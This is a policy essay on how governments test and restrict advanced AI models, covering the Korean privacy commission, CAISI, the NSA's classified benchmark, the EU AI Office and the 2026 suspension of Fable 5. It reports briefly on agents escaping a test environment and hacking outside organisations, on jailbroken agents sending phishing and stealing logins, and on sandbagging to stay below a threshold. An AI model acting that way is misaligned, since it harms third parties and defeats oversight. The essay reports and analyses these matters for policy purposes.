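South Korea's national privacy authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has used a wide range of powers. In March 2024 it recommended that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Naver, make changes. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies* reported that training data included resident registration numbers, which identify individual South Koreans. The commission has also ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Much of its work on chatbots involves reading documents. In March 2026, for example, it announced an assessment of companies' privacy policies.

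Bang Eun-ju's ZDNet Korea article *Privacy Commission to Build 'Safe Support System' for AI Development Risks* (2026) reported on the commission's July plans to inspect new technologies, including AI agents, before anything goes wrong. The plans also include fines of up to 10% of turnover for serious or repeated violations. A bill introduced in February, and still before a parliamentary committee in July, would let the commission order a company to stop a suspected violation before finishing its investigation. The commission also planned to publish a guide to AI agents and personal data by the end of the year.

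Another proposal would let developers of AI projects in the public interest use personal data without anonymising it. The commission would inspect each project, assess its risks and decide whether to approve it. This would be closer to testing systems in advance than a review of privacy policies is. The commission would also have to police the projects it approved, and might be reluctant to admit that an approval was a mistake.

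### Medicine, finance and energy

In both the United States and the EU, software can become a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical use such as diagnosis. Medical device rules therefore cover a product sold to diagnose disease, but usually not a general chatbot built on the same model, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. For products that are covered, the regulator or certification body wants evidence about a particular task and group of patients, and has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus.

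Bank supervisors mostly expect banks to do the testing. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to have their models checked by people who had not built them, and to check models they bought from other companies. Such checks are easier with a credit-scoring formula than with a language model whose developer keeps its training data secret and can update it at any time. If many banks rely on the same model, one flaw could also lead them all to make the same mistake at once, a risk that no single bank can see.

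In April, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced their own AI testing platform, Mjölnir, described in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026). Electricity companies, technology suppliers and researchers can upload models that help run the power grid and test how they perform under attack. The platform measures how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, reveal sensitive data, or perform worse after a failure or break-in. Users can compare models before deciding which to install.

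A specialist body is well suited to judging which actions are unsafe on a power grid. Users can upload open-weight models or models they built themselves to Mjölnir, but presumably not closed models that they can reach only over the internet. Mjölnir also informs decisions without making them. Federal reliability rules for the grid come from a separate regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

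### How British regulators share the work

A bank's AI customer service agent may concern both the financial regulator and the privacy authority. British regulators discuss such overlaps in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The competition authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which handled data protection, set it up in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021.

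The forum has no legal powers of its own. Its members agree on a yearly plan, carry out joint research and work out how their different rules apply to the same technology. In 2024 they began a one-year pilot of an AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies joint answers to questions that concerned at least two of the regulators. The advice was informal, so each regulator could still decide a later case differently.

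This reduces contradictory advice but does not give the regulators a shared team for testing advanced models. UK AISI has such a team but is not a member. The medicines regulator is not a member either, so a company selling an AI product to hospitals has to approach at least that regulator separately.

### A general model in a hospital

A national AI institute might test a general open-weight model and find no serious problem. A French hospital could then install the model, train it further on the hospital's own patient letters and connect it to the hospital's medical records, so that it can draft discharge letters and suggest drug doses.

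| Earlier finding | Does it carry over? | Who must find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives little help with biological or chemical weapons | Mostly, if the version is the same and the new training adds no relevant knowledge | The developer and the institute |
| Its safeguards are hard to defeat | Only if the hospital keeps them and the new training has not weakened them | The hospital and its supplier |
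| It repeats little personal data | Only for the original training data | The hospital, for its patient letters |
| It rarely leaks secrets as an agent | Not reliably, because the records, tools and permissions are new | The hospital and its supplier |
| It scores well on medical exam questions | Not enough to show that its doses are safe for these patients | The maker of the medical product, subject to outside checks |

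The hospital may itself count as the maker if it adapts the model for a medical purpose, though EU law has lighter rules for some devices that hospitals build for their own use.

The hospital would need a new extraction test after training a model further on patient letters, because the model can memorize details from them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether a model would reveal it, so the hospital could not test only patients with many letters. Extraction rates also differed among seven languages, so a good result in English would not show that details from French letters were protected. Further training did not consistently increase the number of details that researchers could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters,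 so the hospital's test might find no problem.

The institute's tests would also not show whether the developer had trained the model lawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the hospital to make its own assessment, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. CNIL's *AI* (2026) offers a tool for tracing which earlier models an open-weight model came from. But the absence of a ruling is only weak evidence that the training was lawful. After the Rome judgment, a hospital checking OpenAI's record would no longer find the Garante's decision in force, even though the court had not decided whether the company broke the law.

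Few hospitals employ anyone who can run a membership inference attack. Hospitals would need the institute or the developer to tell them which model version, languages, tools and safeguards the tests covered, because a "pass" alone would not show them which tests to repeat.

Even a good test of the hospital's finished system would not show how many patients it might harm. If the model made a serious mistake in 0.5% of its suggested doses and doctors asked for 400 a day, it would make about two serious mistakes a day. Pharmacists who caught 90% of them would miss one about every five days. If the hospital then stopped pharmacists from checking doses at night, more mistakes would reach patients even with the same model.

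## Open and secret testing: the American change of 2026

A government can keep four things about an AI test secret: the questions, the threshold (the score that triggers a consequence), the result, and the fact that the test took place. In the United States, "classified" is a legal status. Only people with a security clearance may see classified information, and revealing it can be a crime. The results of an unclassified test may still be kept private. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only about half a dozen assessments of named models.

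The table compares three kinds of American test.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Result | Fact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, 2025 | Some public, some private | None | Published | Published |
| CAISI's tests of unreleased models | Mostly undisclosed | None announced | Mostly undisclosed | Usually only the total number |
| The NSA's hacking benchmark, 2026 | Classified | Classified | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No duty to announce it |

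### What open testing offered

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared them with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so the results describe the models and not the company's online service.

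The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In the security tests, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's refusals. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of the requests, while the American models responded to 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely, on average, than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

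A company choosing a model could use these numbers to decide, for example, that a DeepSeek agent should not read email from strangers. Outside researchers could repeat the public benchmarks, and anyone could criticise the design.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford criticized CAISI's evaluation at length, calling it a "political hit piece". Hartford makes "uncensored" open models and has an obvious interest in the subject, but some of the objections are good. CAISI compared DeepSeek with only one open-weight American model and left out others such as Llama, so readers could not easily tell whether weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common to open models. Hartford also complained that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer, which does not. That difference matters for privacy,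 though a hijacked agent is a problem on any computer.

Hartford also criticized NIST's finding that one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 for similar performance, arguing that CAISI had given no method for it. But Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that CAISI had used a smaller American model for the comparison and had explained the choice and its limits.

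Hartford's two remaining complaints were that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks and that the testing was industrial policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the second complaint by announcing that "American AI dominates". CAISI's next large DeepSeek evaluation bears on both. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found the new Chinese model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, and publishing that result suggests that CAISI was not simply protecting American companies.

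The same evaluation put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI used a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fitted these values to all the scores at once and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

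Private questions may explain part of the disagreement with DeepSeek, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. On a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. V4 Pro may have dropped further because it had already seen the public problems, or just because PortBench is harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell slightly more than V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%, which fits the second explanation. Readers could compare these drops only because CAISI had published all the models' scores, even though it had kept PortBench's questions private.

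### How hacking tests became secret

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Until then, the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety measures. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that the White House's cyber office had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about models like Mythos, and was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) said the administration seemed to prefer the intelligence agencies as testers, and cited a Washington Post report that they and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing.

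Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, giving the intelligence agencies most of what was at stake. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The three had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The director of the NSA makes the final determination and has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence department officials, but not NIST.

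The order does not make entirely clear what the NSA's director determines, because it refers only to "Such a determination" after a sentence about the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* and most commentators took the phrase to mean deciding which models are covered. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in a letter to the White House, took it to mean deciding when to share the results.

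Trump also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets this period before the release to partners, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The early release is meant to let operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, use a model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

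Trump ruled out using section 3 to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the danger. The agencies also got no new money for the work.

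Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's 2024 plan and set further testing tasks. The NSA's director, acting for the defence secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. A plan for computing facilities, due a month earlier, was to include a test range where agencies could try AI on national security work, if Congress provided the money. Trump also told the NSA and the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. These partnerships could include joint red-teaming. A classified annex was to cover more sensitive matters.

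Most of this testing serves the government as a customer. The memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines the last of these as the ability to monitor and correct a system. An agency might therefore test whether its own system stays under human control, but a good result would be of limited use to people outside the government who use the same model with different tools.

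### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) summarised reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the agencies had carried out the order. Companies would still submit models, but most results would stay private. NIST had said that CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations. The Standing reported that number as published evaluations, which makes the loss of public information look larger than it was.

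Senator Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's cyber expertise and did not object to its new role. He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

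CAISI resumed publishing within weeks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, described the Chinese model's hacking ability in detail. GLM-5.2 earned about 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser into working attacks. Six days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. CAISI then assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

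All three are Chinese models whose weights the developers released or planned to release. CAISI seems to have published no separate assessment of a closed American model since the halt, though it still publishes scores for them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also shows Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench, with some of their safeguards switched off. Anyone can therefore see how several leading American models rank on one test of hacking, but there is no full public account of any one of them, including how well its safeguards work.

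Other parts of NIST run open programmes too. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched a platform for testing AI models on data their developers have never seen. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes voluntary tests in a closed environment, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would supply exclusive data. The platform measures useful skills and, despite the genomics task, does not test whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

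### A framework that is neither classified nor public

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and threshold were classified but the framework was not. The government would still keep the framework private. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

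The White House had shown a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and on 4 August it went through the framework with them and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Reporters have pieced together some of the contents. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the meeting said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. The government wants models that are nearly ready for launch, which officials from several agencies will review in high-security environments that log all access. The company's own employees may have limited access during the review.

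The White House also told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Leaving out American open-weight models matters more, because Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer and the NSA can download their models once they are public. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that finds a problem in a closed model after release can add a filter or withdraw the model.

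Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One explained that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests on classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had shared an unreleased model. The NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia.

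The framework was still private in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

### A model that is good at hacking and biology

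Suppose an American company has nearly finished a closed model that is very good at breaking into computers and gives better advice on growing dangerous viruses than any earlier model. In February 2027 the company asks the government whether the model is covered. The NSA runs its benchmark and decides that it is. The company may learn the model's score or only the decision.

On 1 March the company gives officials a copy of the model. They can examine it until 31 March, when the first trusted partners, perhaps electricity companies, are due to receive it. If the officials find that the model can break into a widely used control system, they can tell the company and help choose partners who need the warning. The company sets the public release date itself.

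Section 3 does not assign anyone to question models about viruses, and none of the agencies in charge of the section specialises in biology or chemistry. The officials could presumably test for biological and chemical dangers while they had the model, unless their agreement with the company limited how they could use it. They could also involve the Energy Department, since Trump allowed coordination with other agencies "as appropriate". The unpublished framework or the classified annex to Memorandum 11 may contain more detail.

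CAISI would most likely run the biological test, as its work still includes biosecurity, according to NIST. The company would have to agree to this separately, and CAISI would want to start early enough to have a result before release. Some of CAISI's biological testing is also narrow. The private question set it used on GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that knows a great deal about viruses could still do well on such a test if it had strict filters.

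If CAISI found a serious biological danger, neither the order nor Memorandum 11 would require it to tell the NSA. The biological finding could stay in one agency and the classified hacking finding in another.

If the model in this example were slightly worse at hacking, it would fall below the threshold and the 30-day review would not happen. If the company planned to release the model's weights, the framework would not apply, and the government might not test the model until the weights were public.

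The company could also decline to take part. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that only handing over access is voluntary, and that the NSA applies the label "covered" through a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can use like any other customer. But the NSA can't benchmark an unreleased model without a copy, so a company can avoid the label before release by not asking for the test. It may still hesitate to refuse. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security.

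### The case for secrecy, premise by premise

One argument for secret testing is that tests leak. Questions that appear online end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers scores higher than it otherwise would. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of tasks without having seen the answers, but 30% of the tasks have leaked and it solves all of those. Its score will be 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak can also lower the score. A developer that wanted its model to stay below the NSA's threshold could train it to fail or refuse the leaked tasks, and the government would then wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

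Test questions can also leak during the test. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, whose operators could in principle record the questions. Testing a copy of the model in a secure government facility removes this risk.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, which CAISI and NIST's new platform already do without classifying them. A tester can hide its questions and still publish the scores. Researchers who share Hartford's worry about reproducibility would still have to trust the tester, but the tester could reduce how much they must take on trust by publishing old questions after replacing them, or by letting a few outsiders inspect the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, so readers at least know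 that it did not choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

The next premise is that test results help criminals choose which model to use, by identifying one that is unusually good at hacking and has weak safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyber attacks, and appeared four days before the planned release of the weights.

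The danger depends on what the tester publishes. Attackers can use a working jailbreak or attack program at once, and few people think governments should publish those. A score reveals much less, especially when criminals can run ExploitBench themselves and developers advertise how capable their models are. Defenders can use the same score to decide how quickly to repair their systems. If the developer can fix a flaw, the tester can wait for the fix before publishing.

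The government's own practice also fits badly with this premise. It has published detailed hacking results for open Chinese models, which attackers can download and strip of their safeguards, but has withheld assessments of closed American ones, whose developers can block a user. A warning about Chinese models may be worth the risk because their developers may not cooperate on fixes, but the case for publication would then depend on what readers can do with the information, and customers of American companies could also use a warning.

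Secrecy also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract attackers. Someone who stole the NSA's results would learn which models were most dangerous while the public still didn't know.

The strongest premise in the case for secret testing is that some tests need secret knowledge, such as the NSA's knowledge of unpublished software flaws. ExploitBench uses flaws that developers have already repaired, so it can't measure how a model would do against the systems that matter most to the agency. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, still thought the NSA's expertise was critical.

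The NSA could use secrets in its test questions and still announce that a model had passed the threshold, without describing any of the tasks. It could also split the benchmark into a secret part and an open part that outsiders could repeat. A large difference between the two scores would be worth investigating. The Federation of American Scientists similarly wants verifiable evidence to replace "institutional faith" in decisions about advanced AI.

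A secret threshold is particularly hard on developers whose models score close to it. Suppose the benchmark has 41 tasks, as ExploitBench does, and the threshold is half of them. A model with an even chance on each independent task has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so luck decides whether it reaches the threshold. A developer that could see its score and the threshold would know to ask for a second run. With 400 tasks the standard error would be only 2.5 points, but developers have not been told how many tasks the NSA uses. One argument for hiding the exact threshold is that a company might otherwise adjust its model to score just below it. A public description of the level, such as "can attack a defended company network without help", would tell a developer roughly how close its model was and would be harder to exploit.

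None of these premises applies to the framework, which sets out the procedure and which the White House did not consider secret enough to classify. Cairncross has argued that ordinary regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and that the government needs a flexible arrangement with companies. That is a reason to revise the rules often, but officials can revise a public document as easily as a private one.

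People who otherwise disagree about AI policy have criticised the unpublished framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, fears a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, thinks a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing, and has co-sponsored a bill to that effect, the FRONTIER Act. Few companies were present on 4 August, and smaller developers worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and had no public document to check.

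## The power to test and the power to act

Under the American framework, the government can only ask for access to a model, so a company can decline. A government can also let an agency demand access, with a penalty for refusing. Publishing the findings is a separate power, and a company can lose customers as a result even if nobody orders it to make changes. The strongest power is to restrict a model by ordering changes to it, limiting who may use it or taking it off the market.

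The same agency doesn't always have both powers. UK AISI tests models but has no power to restrict them. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted two models that it does not seem to have tested.

| Body | Ask for access | Demand access | Publish findings | Restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | No | As far as its superiors allow | No |
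| UK AISI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NSA, under the order of June 2026 | Yes | No | No duty to | No |
| BIS | Leaves testing to others | Leaves testing to others | Its letter to the developer was confidential | Yes, through export licences |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, except business secrets | Yes |

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office is the only body in the table with all four powers, though they formally belong to the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control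 among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could only discuss compliance with developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another. Article 91 lets the office require documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. Article 93 then lets it order the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

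The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the limit above €9 billion. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out.

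A right to test a model is worth little if the developer can supply a restricted version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore lets the European Commission request every level of access that the developer's own employees have to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't record the test questions. CAISI had no such protection when it tested closed American models through cloud services.

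The Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before it has proved a violation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can also examine the Commission's file.

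### Who does the work in Europe

The AI Office can have outside experts carry out an evaluation. It can choose them from a list drawn up after a public call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire contractors through a procurement procedure. Before appointing anyone, the Commission has to consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with an AI developer, or has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. Many people with the right skills have worked for the developers, so the Commission may sometimes have to choose between a more skilled expert and a more independent one.

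The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. They can issue the warnings that lead to an evaluation, but they must request information from a developer through the Commission. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, can develop test methods for the office but has no enforcement powers under the Act.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most finished AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on another company's model. If an authority can't complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information.

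The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records that Parliament approved amendments on 16 June 2026. They belong to a package that moved some of this work to Brussels. The AI Office now enforces the rules for systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people who have not consented. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the August date for general-purpose models. For models that were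 on the market before August 2025, PPC Land reports, full enforcement does not start until August 2027.

The office may not have enough staff for all this work. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small, and cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. UK AISI, which does no enforcement, already has about 200 staff.

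So far the office seems to have used only the mildest of its formal powers, which is to request information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

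In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says the companies had volunteered documents but the office had found them insufficient.

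Lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and an agent can do damage during a test before it is sold. The Act does address the period before release, though, by requiring a company to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

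The office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By early December there was no public sign that it had forced a developer to hand over a model, restricted one or imposed a fine.

### Testing by agreement

The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, but did not require anyone to publish the test results or cover every leading company. If a developer ignores a warning, CAISI or UK AISI can only tell ministers or the public, provided their superiors allow it.

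Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The US government still forced the model off the market three days after its release.

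### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

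BIS used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting semiconductors to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

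The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a chatbot's answer to a foreigner's question is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code, and BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

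Commerce's best reply is that access could give away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival collects a huge number of a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The essay doubts this argument because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a computer program, even though a skilled engineer can recover the source code from it with a lot of work. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

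It is less clear whose test the decision relied on. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. No CAISI test from before the letter seems to be public, and Anthropic said on the day of the letter that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

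Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If weaker models already on sale could do the same work, removing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. The best defence of the decision is that someone had got past the safeguards within three days of release, and officials did not know what the next person would find.

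The episode lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The clearest evidence of the government's own testing therefore dates from after the suspension.

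Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Such approval sounds like a licence, though the order of 2 June had ruled out licensing under its own framework. Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the export controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal.

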